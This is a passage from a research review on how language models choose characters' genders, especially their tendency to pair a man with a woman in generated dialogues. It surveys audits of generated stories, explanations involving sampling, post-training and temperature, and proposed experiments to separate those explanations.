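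| Horton and colleagues | Adults' daily contacts with adults | 41% to 44% | +0.12 to +0.18 |
| Miller and colleagues | Household and other close ties | 37% | +0.26 |

Of the textbook's 48 dialogues, 14 are between two men and 14 are between two women. Its share of mixed pairs is close to that in the contact surveys, but the sample is too small to rule out the 50% expected if each speaker's gender were chosen by coin toss.

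Existing media could serve as a third baseline, especially for judging whether a model exaggerates the habits of human writers, but it is a poor guide to real life. Films have twice as many male parts as female ones, and they may also exaggerate the differences between men and women. In *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) used the scripts of 160 US films to build descriptions of 734 leading characters, 34% of them women. They had GPT-5-mini answer three questions about gender from the World Values Survey as each character would. The answers for male and female characters differed more than those of real American men and women. Some of this gap may come from gender assumptions in GPT-5-mini, since its prompts included the characters' names, but the result is another reason not to treat films as a neutral standard.

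The fourth option is to decide what the mix should be. A textbook publisher might want a third of the dialogues to be between two men, a third between two women and a third between a man and a woman, which gives a pairing correlation of +0.33. Another publisher might reserve some dialogues for non-binary speakers. The human sources in the table are no guide to that choice, because all of them recorded only two categories. Publishers have long had advice on such choices. Marinari mentions *On Balance*, a set of guidelines for non-sexist English textbooks published in Britain in 1994.

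Choosing among these baselines is partly a value judgement, because each suits a different question. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity is meaningful only in context, and that the people affected should help decide which differences matter. Data on real conversations can show how often women talk to women, but not whether a language course should copy, improve on or ignore that figure. A company that makes training data for a customer service chatbot and a textbook publisher could reasonably choose different baselines. Both should choose before seeing the results, since it is easy to find a baseline afterwards that makes a corpus look good.

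The choice of baseline makes little difference for GPT-4o's pairings, because even the lowest plausible estimate, 76% mixed, is far above every baseline considered here. It would matter much more if, for example, a new prompt lowered the mixed share to 55%, with equal numbers of men and women. That share would be close to the 50% expected from independent pairing and to the share in the films, but still well above the share in the contact surveys.

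## How gender is tested in generated stories and characters

Researchers have tested stories, biographies and character sketches for gender bias far more often than dialogues. These tests, or audits, usually leave the character's gender open, as a test of dialogue defaults should, and they cover many more models than the localisation study did. Their results seem to conflict, since some find that models write mostly women and others find hardly any women. Most audits look at one main character at a time, which limits what they can show about pairs.

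### Short tests and longer texts

The most common bias tests use even less text than a story. One, from the BIG-bench collection, gives a model an occupation and the word "is", as in "accountant is", and measures how likely the next word is to be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether such results predict bias in the longer texts that people ask for. They tested nine models, including GPT-4, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 2, on 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

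The models also wrote three kinds of longer text about each occupation: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of someone in the job who uses an AI product, and a very short paragraph for an English learner. The English exercise most resembles the language-lesson dialogues discussed earlier, but it describes only one person, and the model is prompted to use many third-person pronouns, which makes it hard to leave that person's gender unspecified.

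In the 2024 version of the study, Lum and colleagues explain how they scored the texts. They classed each one as male or female by the majority of its gendered pronouns and dropped any text that had none. For each occupation, they then subtracted the female share of texts from the male share. The skew score is the average of these differences. The neutrality score ignores the plus and minus signs before averaging, so a perfectly balanced model scores 0. The stereotype score counts a difference as positive if it favours the gender that is more common in the job, and as negative if it doesn't. Three invented models show why one score isn't enough:

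| Invented model | Skew | Neutrality | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every character is a woman | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every character has the job's majority gender | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the characters in every job are women | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between results on the short test and results on the longer texts. Using the short test to pick the least biased model was no better than picking at random. In the 2024 version, for example, the middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of the three sizes on every short test, but it was the least biased on only two of the nine combinations of score and longer task, compared with the three expected by chance.

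The longer tasks didn't predict each other well either, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced English exercises. With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Still, its results don't support judging a model's dialogues by its score on another task. Lum and colleagues say the same caution applies to their own exercises, and that a teacher worried about gender balance would need to test the specific use.

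### More women, in a stereotyped order

In longer stories about people at work, recent models have mostly written about women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for a story opening with a main character in a given occupation. The prompt requested the character's full name but didn't mention gender. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 per model. A program inferred gender from the character's name, and its labels matched human labels in 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

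Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters, depending on the model. They made up at least 80% in 35 of the occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Most characters were women even in some jobs that people associate slightly more with men, such as lawyer.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared this ranking with one from US labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of occupations in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders.

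All ten models matched the ratings more closely than they matched the labour statistics. The average tau was 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the labour statistics, so about 82% and 78% of pairs of jobs were in the same order, ignoring ties. The gap is modest, and some of it may come from the labour statistics, which often group several jobs together. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one labour figure, which can't be used to rank them.

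A model can write more women and still rank jobs in a stereotyped order, because the share of women in each job can rise without changing the ranking. Suppose an older version makes 80% of nurses, 40% of lawyers and 5% of carpenters women, and a newer version raises those shares to 99%, 85% and 30%. Every job has a larger share of women, but nurses still have the largest and carpenters the smallest.

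Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the surplus of women. GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy use of post-training, made men the main characters in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, so comparing one model before and after post-training would be a better test.

### Different words for women and men

*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how models describe the women they write, which a head count or ranking does not show. The prompts asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for a persona or biography of someone in one of 63 occupations, such as an engineer, without specifying gender. Women again outnumbered men in most occupations, including many that are mostly male in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Llama never included non-binary people, and GPT-4o-mini included none in 35 of the 63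 occupations.

To compare portrayals, Mickel and colleagues kept generating texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each prompt and occupation. This took about 1,000 texts on average, because texts about men were often scarce. They skipped occupations in which either gender made up less than 10% of the texts, so the study can't show how models describe men in the most one-sided jobs.

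They then listed the words that were significantly more common for each gender. For engineers in GPT-4o-mini's texts, the women's list included "empowered" and "young", and the men's included "startup" and "technical". They made two more lists from prompts that did specify a woman or a man, removed pronouns, and measured which of these each original list resembled more:

score = average distance to the specified women's words − average distance to the specified men's words

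The distance comes from a program that represents words as sets of numbers, so that words with similar uses are close together. For each word, the measure counts only the nearest word on the other list. A negative score means a list is closer to the words for specified women. Women's lists were closer to those for specified women, and men's to those for specified men, in every occupation and model the researchers could test. If a model wrote the same biographies for everyone and chose the gender at random, the scores for women and men should be about the same. The resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

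This score alone doesn't prove that the descriptions are stereotyped, since a word such as "female" would also affect it. The words themselves are better evidence. Groups of related words with "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "inspire" and "advocate" in them were more typical of women, and a group with "sports" and "basketball" was more typical of men.

Many of the words the model uses for women are compliments, but Mickel and colleagues argue from social science research that these words do harm. For example, they say words such as "diversity" and "advocate" portray fighting inequality as women's job. The finding that the model describes female and male engineers differently doesn't depend on that interpretation.

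Similar tests would work for dialogue, but they would need many more texts. Comparing men and women within mixed pairs would take fewer dialogues than comparing how women talk to women and to men, because every mixed pair provides one speaker of each gender. If only 2% of dialogues were between two women, as in the localisation study, a researcher would need about 5,000 dialogues to collect 100 of them.

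Another approach is to change the gender of the person the text is for. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) replaces "daughter" with "son" in requests for children's stories, then compares the roles, activities and traits in the results. Its principle is that if a request doesn't mention the child's interests, changing the child's gender shouldn't systematically narrow what the characters can do. A language teacher could apply the same test by requesting practice dialogues for a girl and for a boy.

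### Neutral animals and missing females

Models can also avoid choosing a gender, but most audits of human characters don't count these cases. *Neutrality Bites* tested for this by having models complete lines about talking animals, such as "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, ...". It used six models, seven animals and four settings, and generated 50 stories for each combination at each of up to three levels of randomness, for a total of 23,800.

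Finding the animal's gender required coreference resolution, because "she" in a story about a bear and a farmer could refer to either of them. A program called FastCoref linked the pronouns to the characters, and the researchers checked 200 stories by hand, 50 for each of its four labels. All 50 masculine labels were correct, but 10 of the 50 stories labelled feminine had no feminine animal. The researchers later reviewed the stories labelled neutral or without pronouns, but they don't mention reviewing the feminine ones, so the already tiny number of feminine animals may be too high.

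Overall, 40.6% of the stories had a masculine animal and 2.2% a feminine one. Another 38.2% used neutral pronouns, nearly always "it", and 19% just repeated the animal's name.

For comparison, the researchers used a survey in which 1,327 people completed almost the same line. The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures and leaves out the neutral stories.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
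|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People in the survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

In stories with the river setting, the only one the survey used, people wrote feminine animals nearly five times as often as the models did. They also wrote more masculine ones. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.8% were feminine. When the models' stories from all settings are included, people wrote feminine animals about six times as often. The survey respondents were followers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, and may not be typical of the public.

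A character's gender depended heavily on the kind of animal. More than half of the feminine characters were cats, including all nine that Mistral generated. Only 8 of the 3,400 bears were feminine. Changing the randomness setting had little effect on the imbalance.

*Neutrality Bites* argues that avoiding gender can leave out female characters. Nearly every animal given a gender in the stories is male, though a model may seem unbiased because it writes "it" for most animals. Girls who read the stories would rarely find a character like themselves. The researchers support inclusive language for people but don't count these stories as examples of it.

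Neutral stories seem to hide the gender imbalance rather than cause it. OLMo wrote the most neutral stories, yet females were almost as common among its gendered animals as in the survey. Mistral was the second most neutral and had almost no females. The researchers speculate that developers may have trained models to be neutral as a safeguard against bias.

The same problem could affect a count of dialogues. Suppose a model writes 100 dialogues, of which 60 have at least one speaker of unclear gender, 38 are between a man and a woman, and 2 are between two people of the same gender. The dialogues between a man and a woman make up 38% of the total, but 95% of those in which both genders are clear. Researchers should report both figures, because a new prompt could lower the first without changing the second if it only made the model leave speakers' genders unclear more often.

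### Why some tests find mostly women and others almost none

Differences between the models can't fully explain why these results conflict, because GPT-4o was used both in tests that found a surplus of women and in tests that found a surplus of men.

| Test | What GPT-4o wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | English stories about a named person with a given job | Far more women than in the labour force |
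| *Neutrality Bites* | English stories about a talking animal | 40% masculine, 3% feminine |
| *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* | French, German and Russian workplace dialogues | Mostly masculine words |
| Vasselli and colleagues | Biographies of two speakers | Nearly equal numbers of men and women |

One likely reason is the type of character. Researchers and journalists have given a lot of attention to female doctors and male nurses in generated text, so developers have had reason to train models to write more women in jobs such as doctor. *Neutrality Bites* suggests that developers are much less likely to have done this for animal characters such as bears. The study included no human characters, so it couldn't test this explanation directly.

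Prompts that don't mention an occupation may also produce more men than women. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that all but one of the models it tested showed a strong tendency toward male characters in short stories when the prompt gave the characters no traits. Adding a stereotypically male trait strengthened this tendency, and adding a stereotypically female one weakened it.

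The prompt also determines whether the model has to choose a gender. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, which usually indicates one. The animal prompt didn't, so the model could write "the pig". The methods of identifying gender suit these prompts but count different things. Classifying by name gives almost every lawyer a gender, while classifying by pronoun leaves more than half of the animals without one.

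Language may matter too, because French, German and Russian require gendered forms more often than English does. But the workplace study counted words instead of people, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from language.

Results also differ between versions of a model, so a gender default measured on one version may be wrong for the next. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals masculine, while the older GPT-4o made 40% masculine. In *Identity by Design*, Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues (2025) had thirteen models write profiles for a team of AI agents. When the prompts didn't specify a gender, a judging model classed 75% of the profiles from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as women, but 75% of those from its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, as men.

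### From one character to two

Audits of single characters can't detect whether a model pairs men with women by default, however many characters they include. Suppose a model wrote 100 dialogues for each of Lum and colleagues' 40 occupations, always between a man and a woman with the same job. Half the speakers in every job would be women, so the model would score 0, the best possible result, for skew, neutrality and stereotype. Chen and colleagues' head count wouldn't reveal the default either.

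When a prompt sets the genders of both characters, the story can't show which genders the model would have chosen. *From Individuals to Interactions* uses 1,440 prompts, each with an image and a scene, and each asks for a story about a male and a female character. It can compare the roles of men and women, but only in mixed-gender pairs.

In the stories about romantic partners that Shieh and colleagues collected, the models could choose both partners' genders. Across all the stories in their study, women appeared slightly more often than their share of the US population, with a typical ratio of 1.07, but couples made up of two women appeared at only 0.28 times the expected rate. Counting how often women appear can therefore miss large differences in how the models pair characters. The result covers only couples, so it provides little evidence of how the models would pair colleagues or friends.

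Rampazzo and colleagues provide more general evidence, although they didn't study pairing. In their system, a model first writes a profile of a psychologist, whose gender the researchers either set or leave open. The model then takes the role of that psychologist and writes profiles of the other team members, including several experts. The prompt doesn't set the experts' genders. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini classified the experts by gender, leaving out those it called non-binary or uncertain.

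| Psychologist | Experts classed as men | Experts classed as women |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | 47% | 48% |
| A man | 18% | 76% |
| Gender not specified | 33% | 58% |

Male experts were more than twice as common with female psychologists as with male ones. If half the psychologists were women and half were men, about 65% of the psychologist-expert pairs with two clear genders would be a man and a woman, compared with 50% if the psychologist's gender had no effect on the expert's.

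The effect was very large in some models. Claude Sonnet 4 made 71% of all its profiles men when the psychologist was a woman, and 92% women when the psychologist was a man. These figures include the psychologists themselves, so the difference among the other team members was probably greater. In Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, women made up 86% of the profiles when the psychologist was a woman and 40% when the psychologist was a man.

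These results resemble the preference for mixed pairs that Dawkins and colleagues found in some translation systems, and they come from newer models that invented the characters themselves. They are indirect evidence about dialogue, because the psychologist writes the experts' profiles but doesn't talk to them. No human checked GPT-4o-mini's labels. Rampazzo and colleagues also write in their summary that the profiles often match the psychologist's gender, but their figures for experts don't support this.

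A more direct test would change Chen and colleagues' prompt to request a conversation between two lawyers, both with full names, and use the same program to infer their genders. Giving both speakers the same job would rule out job stereotypes as the cause of any surplus of male-female pairs.

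## Asking the model for variety, and why the default survives

The easiest way to try to change a default is to add an instruction to the prompt. When Vasselli and colleagues did this with one model, 88% of the pairs were still male-female. Kazemi and colleagues tested three instructions on eight models. They studied single characters instead of pairs, but theirs is the most direct test so far of whether instructions change the genders that models choose.

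### Direct questions and generated scripts

Kazemi and colleagues first surveyed 695 adults (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States) about 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities. Respondents rated who most often does each one in their country, from −2 (almost always men) to 2 (almost always women). The researchers recruited them through Facebook, so they were probably younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. The American answers about occupations still had a correlation of 0.95 with official employment figures. For the Indian answers, the correlation was only 0.42, but it was 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer.

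The researchers then tested GPT-5.1, four general-purpose open models from Meta and Mistral, and three models adapted for Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian languages. In explicit elicitation, they asked the models the survey question directly. In implicit elicitation, they asked for a piece of media, such as a short video script, about a person of a given nationality in one of the 22 roles. They scored the main character 2 for a woman, −2 for a man and 0 if the gender was unclear.

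The generated media scored 0.72 lower than the direct answers, with a 95% range of 0.34 to 1.10. Replacing 18 women with men in every 100 main characters would lower the average by the same amount. Six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men, and only the Kenyan model, UlizaLlama3, shifted towards women.

The shift did not make every role more stereotyped. The average score for playing with children fell from 1.31 to −0.52, so the models described it as women's work but mostly wrote about men doing it. Seven roles shifted toward women instead. The score for legislators rose from −1.44 to −0.66, so the scripts had more female legislators than the direct answers implied.

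The shift was much larger in some languages than in others. This table shows the average scores as male shares, counting each character of unclear gender as half male.

| Country and prompt language | Direct answers, male share | Generated media, male share | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | −0.64 |
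| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | −0.44 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | −0.30 |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | −0.23 |

The last four shifts are not statistically significant. The researchers seem to have pooled the English scripts across nationalities, since every English row shows 51.3%. The Hausa result may not be fully comparable, because the published Hausa example is a request for a video about several doctors, not one.

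Some of the overall shift comes from the scoring, because a direct answer can be moderate ("most often women"), while a main character is usually either a man or a woman. When the researchers reduced both to the same three-point scale, about three-quarters of the shift remained. The shift shrank to between −0.42 and −0.58 when they replaced GPT-4o-mini, which had scored the direct answers, with three other methods.

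### Three instructions to change the main character

Kazemi and colleagues compared four versions of the media request: the original and three with an added instruction.

| Version | Added instruction | Main characters | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | | 0.45 for GPT-5.1 |
| Balanced | Include diverse and balanced representation across genders | Overshot towards women in seven of eight models | −0.22 for GPT-5.1 |
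| Debias | Do not default to a male protagonist | Overshot towards women in seven of eight models | −0.09 for GPT-5.1 |
| Realism | Match the actual demographics of the role in that country | No overshoot | No reliable gain in any model |

The correlation shows whether the roles with the most female characters are also the ones people most associate with women. A low value isn't always a failure, because a model that made exactly half of the characters women in every role would satisfy a user who wanted equal numbers, even though its scripts wouldn't correlate with the survey. The overshoot is a clearer failure, because the "balanced" instruction did not produce a balance.

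The "realism" instruction asked for the pattern that the survey measures, but the models' correlations with the survey changed by between −0.19 and 0.01. The largest gain for any instruction and model was 0.02, which is too small to mean much. When asked directly, the models could describe who does these jobs fairly accurately, and the five general-purpose models' answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey, but telling the models to use that knowledge in a script did not make them do so.

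The language of the prompts may have contributed to the overshoot. This test covered all four nationalities, which only the English prompts did elsewhere in the study. If these prompts were also in English, the characters were already close to gender balance without the instruction, so even a moderate shift towards women would have gone too far. The same instruction might work better in Hindi, where the scripts were mostly about men.

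The study also had no placebo instruction unrelated to gender, such as a request for a vivid setting. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't fully separate the effect of mentioning gender from the effect of adding any instruction at all.

Still, these instructions seem to have changed the characters' genders a lot, while the one in the localisation study changed the pairs only a little. This may be because models apply an instruction to each output separately, even when it describes a whole set. A model can avoid a male default within one script by writing about a woman, and if it does so in every script, the set has too many women. But it can't vary the pairs within one dialogue.

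### One dialogue at a time

The pairing default may survive for at least five reasons, which could all be true at once. Training text could supply a preference for mixed pairs, post-training and sampling settings could strengthen it, and the form of the request could prevent an instruction from correcting it. No experiment on gender pairing has yet confirmed any of the five explanations, so this section calls an explanation "supported" if experiments on other choices point to it and "conjectured" if it only fits the known facts.

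The first explanation is that a request to vary the gender combinations applies to the whole corpus, but each call to the model produces only one dialogue. A single male-female pair never violates the request, because other dialogues could always provide the variety. GPT-4o had no record of the other dialogues, so its input didn't show whether the corpus needed another pair of women.

The missing record can't be the whole explanation, because it matters only if the model is bad at choosing randomly. A model that chose each pair at random would produce a varied corpus without a record, just as a coin lands heads about half the time with no record of earlier tosses.

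Many instruction-tuned models can't sample from a probability distribution even when they can describe it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls, it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time.

They then tried ten kinds of prompt on five such tasks. In this table, error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested split.

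| Prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one choice per call | 0.52 |
| The same, with a statement that models are biased | 0.52 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| A list of many choices in one call | 0.03 |
| A statement of the probabilities in one call | 0.03 |

Naming the bias made no difference. The localisation prompt used roughly this approach, with a warning against making every pair a man and a woman. Having the model write many choices in one call almost eliminated the error. The comparison isn't exact, because Jang and colleagues gave the model precise percentages, while Vasselli and colleagues only asked for variety.

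Other models' choices also depend on how they are requested. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in which requesting a batch of choices in one call gave different results from requesting them in independent calls.

Forbidding a model's most common answer may not produce variety. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. A prompt that banned male-female pairs might also replace one default with another.

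Working through a random procedure step by step can fail because the model has to invent the random outcomes. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) gives an example in which a model had to return 1 with a probability of 75%. The model proposed flipping three coins and returning 0 only if all three were heads, then assumed that the flips were tails, heads and tails. The procedure was also wrong, since it would return 1 with a probability of 87.5%.

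A better procedure combines many small choices. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string of characters and then use it to pick an answer. One way is to add up the characters' numerical codes and see whether the total is odd or even. Suppose the model favours characters with odd codes and chooses one 60% of the time. If its choices are independent, the total of five codes is even with this probability:

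(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.6)⁵) / 2 = 49.98%

The bias in each character almost disappears from the total. With this method, GPT-4o's error fell by 72% for an even choice between two options and by 92% for an uneven one. All five models tested improved on the uneven choices, but QwQ-32B got slightly worse on the even one, where its error was already small.

The model produced variety in this experiment without a record of its other answers, so a record isn't essential. Separate calls and poor random choice together are therefore a supported explanation for the default, and a better one than separate calls alone. Nobody has yet used random strings to choose the genders in a dialogue.

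### Post-training and typical answers

Post-training may be one reason models choose so predictably. When a model's outputs narrow to the most typical answer, this is called mode collapse. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared versions of models with and without post-training at generating random numbers, playing games that reward unpredictability, and writing creatively. The versions without post-training consistently did better. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared 15 usable pairs of models, and in every pair the version trained to follow instructions chose numbers less evenly.

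Jang and colleagues measured the change stage by stage in OLMo 2, a model whose whole training process is public. Its average error was 0.24 after learning from raw text, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Additional training alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. In another model family, Qwen2.5, the error changed only from 0.20 to 0.17 when a version was specialised in code through extra training on text without instructions, while the version trained to follow instructions had an error of 0.54.

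The default may survive partly because of how developers reward answers. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say* that standard post-training scores each answer individually, whereas a distribution is a property of many answers. Training can therefore leave the distribution unaddressed, as the prompt did in the localisation study.

People's taste for familiar text could add to this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this taste typicality bias and model it as part of the reward that an answer receives:

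reward = true quality + α × log(probability before post-training) + noise

If α is above zero, a more typical answer gets a higher reward than an equally good but less typical one. Zhang and colleagues estimated α by comparing how helpful human raters had found the answers in 6,874 pairs, where the raters had judged both answers in each pair equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure typicality.

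They then derived what this reward does to a model's choices among equally good answers:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model originally chose a mixed pair 60% of the time and a same-gender pair 40%, and raters liked both equally. The mixed share would rise to 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%, with γ at 3, and to 92% with γ at 6. These values are only examples, since nobody has estimated γ for gender pairs.

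Typicality bias can't account for all of the narrowing. Mistral 7B's developers describe its post-training as learning from example answers, without reinforcement learning from human preferences, yet its error in Jang and colleagues' tests rose from 0.20 to 0.45. OLMo 2 also got worse before its preference training began.

Training doesn't always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model with too much variety or too little, depending on the model and the data. In Jang and colleagues' tests, post-training made Llama 3.1 8B worse at simulating a fair coin toss but better at a 70/30 choice.

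Most tests of mode collapse repeat one prompt many times, but each of Vasselli and colleagues' requests in the localisation study contained a different conversation. Mode collapse could explain why GPT-4o would give one conversation the same pair every time, but not why it favoured a mixed pair for so many different conversations.

Changing the prompt can change which pairing a model writes most often. When Rios-Sialer began a love story with a clearly male nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote more same-sex couples than when the opening didn't specify the nurse's gender.

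Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the diversity that the model had before post-training. The method might help with gender pairs, but it is meant to recover the variety in the original training text. If most dialogues in that text are between a man and a woman, most of the generated ones will be too.

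Other researchers had less success with prompts. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. Arabi and colleagues' best method without retraining removed only 19% of the error in a small Qwen model. Evidence suggests that post-training makes models' choices more predictable in general, but its effect on gender pairs is untested.

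### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks the next word or part of a word. At 1, the model samples from its original probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest options. If a choice has two options and the likelier one has probability p, its probability at temperature T is:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.2, the exponent 1/T is 5. A preference of 70% therefore becomes 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 98.6%. The table gives more examples.

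| At temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.3 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% | 66% | 73% |
| 60% | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 70% | 84% | 94% | 99% |

A low temperature can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty, though it can't create a preference from an even choice. Kazemi and colleagues generated their media at a temperature of 0.3, so some of their scripts may have been more one-sided than they would have been at 1.

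Vasselli and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 for localisation and decoding but don't state the temperature for the biographies, where GPT-4o chose the genders. If it was also 0.2, a preference of only 60% for a mixed pair could produce a figure like theirs. If it was 1, GPT-4o's preference must have been much stronger. The calculation also treats the pair as a single choice, while a model writing a biography chooses names and genders over several steps.

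*Neutrality Bites* found that temperature made no significant difference to the animals' genders. But it tested five of its six models only at temperatures between 0.75 and 1.25, and the sixth between 0.5 and 0.9. According to the formula, a preference of 70% at temperature 1 would rise only from 66% to 76% as the temperature fell from 1.25 to 0.75. The study is therefore weak evidence about a setting as low as 0.2.

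Raising the temperature may not remove a strong default. For some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o assigned one answer such a high probability that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum available was 2. GPT-4o also repeated the same answer across calls at a temperature of 1, so this kind of repetition doesn't require a low temperature. With some recent reasoning models, users can't change the temperature.

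The effect of temperature on a two-way choice is a mathematical fact. Its role in the localisation study is conjectured.

### Balance within one conversation

A model could also treat one man and one woman as the fair choice. Developers try to stop models from favouring either gender, and in a two-person scene with only men and women, the only equal split is one of each. If a model does this, asking it for gender balance would strengthen the default, because it would balance each dialogue rather than the corpus as a whole, leaving no same-gender pairs.

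The results from Kazemi and colleagues are compatible with this idea but don't test it. Their scripts usually had one main character, so the models couldn't balance genders within a script and had to meet the request in some other way.

This idea is conjecture, and it fits the first result of the localisation study, in which every pair was mixed, better than the second. That is because the revised prompt named the man-and-woman pair as the pattern to avoid, which is hard to read as a request for one of each. If the idea is right, conversations between four colleagues should also tend to have two men and two women. Assigning each speaker's gender by coin toss would produce that split only 37.5% of the time.

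### Films, textbooks and other training text

The preference for mixed pairs may come from the novels, scripts and language lessons in a model's training text.

The best evidence that training text affects characters' genders is UlizaLlama3, the only model in Kazemi and colleagues' study that shifted towards women. Its developers had trained it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on the same original model, shifted towards men by 0.75. The comparison is suggestive, but the two models worked in different languages and differed in other ways.

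Kazemi and colleagues also compare their scripts with film and television. Across the five general-purpose models, the male share was 44% in direct answers and 66% in generated media, compared with about 75% in studies of human-made media. The researchers suggest that models reflect the media they learned from, and note that much of the Yoruba storytelling on the web comes from Nigerian films.

This doesn't explain mixed pairs, though. If 75% of speakers were men and a model paired speakers at random, 56% of dialogues would be between two men and only 37.5% would be mixed.

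Human sources with known pairings are also much less one-sided than GPT-4o was. The mixed share was 53% of lines in the screenplays and 42% of dialogues in the Italian textbook discussed earlier. Copying these sources would not produce GPT-4o's 88%, so something else would have to amplify the pattern.

Under the formulas for post-training and temperature, turning 53% into 88% requires a combined exponent of about 17. A temperature of 0.2 gives an exponent of 5, which is multiplied by the exponent from post-training, so the latter would have to be a little over 3. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it treats the pair as one choice and uses film lines in place of whole dialogues.

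Some of the textbook pattern could also have come from the prompts, since the localisation study started from conversations for English learners. Evidence supports training text as an explanation for the genders of single characters, but its role in the genders of pairs is only conjecture.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All of these experiments should use scenes that give no clue to either speaker's gender, and change one thing at a time.

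| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No record of other dialogues | Add a running count of earlier pairings to each request | The mixed share falls more than it does with a count of something irrelevant |
| Post-training | Have every released stage of one open model complete the same scenes at temperature 1 | The mixed share rises from stage to stage |
| Low temperature | Repeat the same requests at 0.2, 0.5 and 1 | The mixed share falls as the temperature rises |
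| Balance within one dialogue | Add a request for gender balance | The mixed share rises more than it does with a placebo instruction |
| Patterns in training text | Train copies of one small model on dialogues that differ only in their pairings | Each copy reproduces the pairings it learned from, before any post-training |

The running-count experiment should also include a version in which the model has no count but writes a random string first. If the string works as well as the count, the main problem is that the model is bad at choosing randomly, not that it lacks a count. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, by Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, is a useful template. It compares answers generated independently, answers listed in one pass, and answers written one after another with the earlier ones in view.

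To test whether asking for balance works, researchers need to start with a share of mixed pairs well below 100%, so that it has room to rise. Models without post-training may not follow instructions, so researchers would have to give them the beginning of a biography or script to continue.

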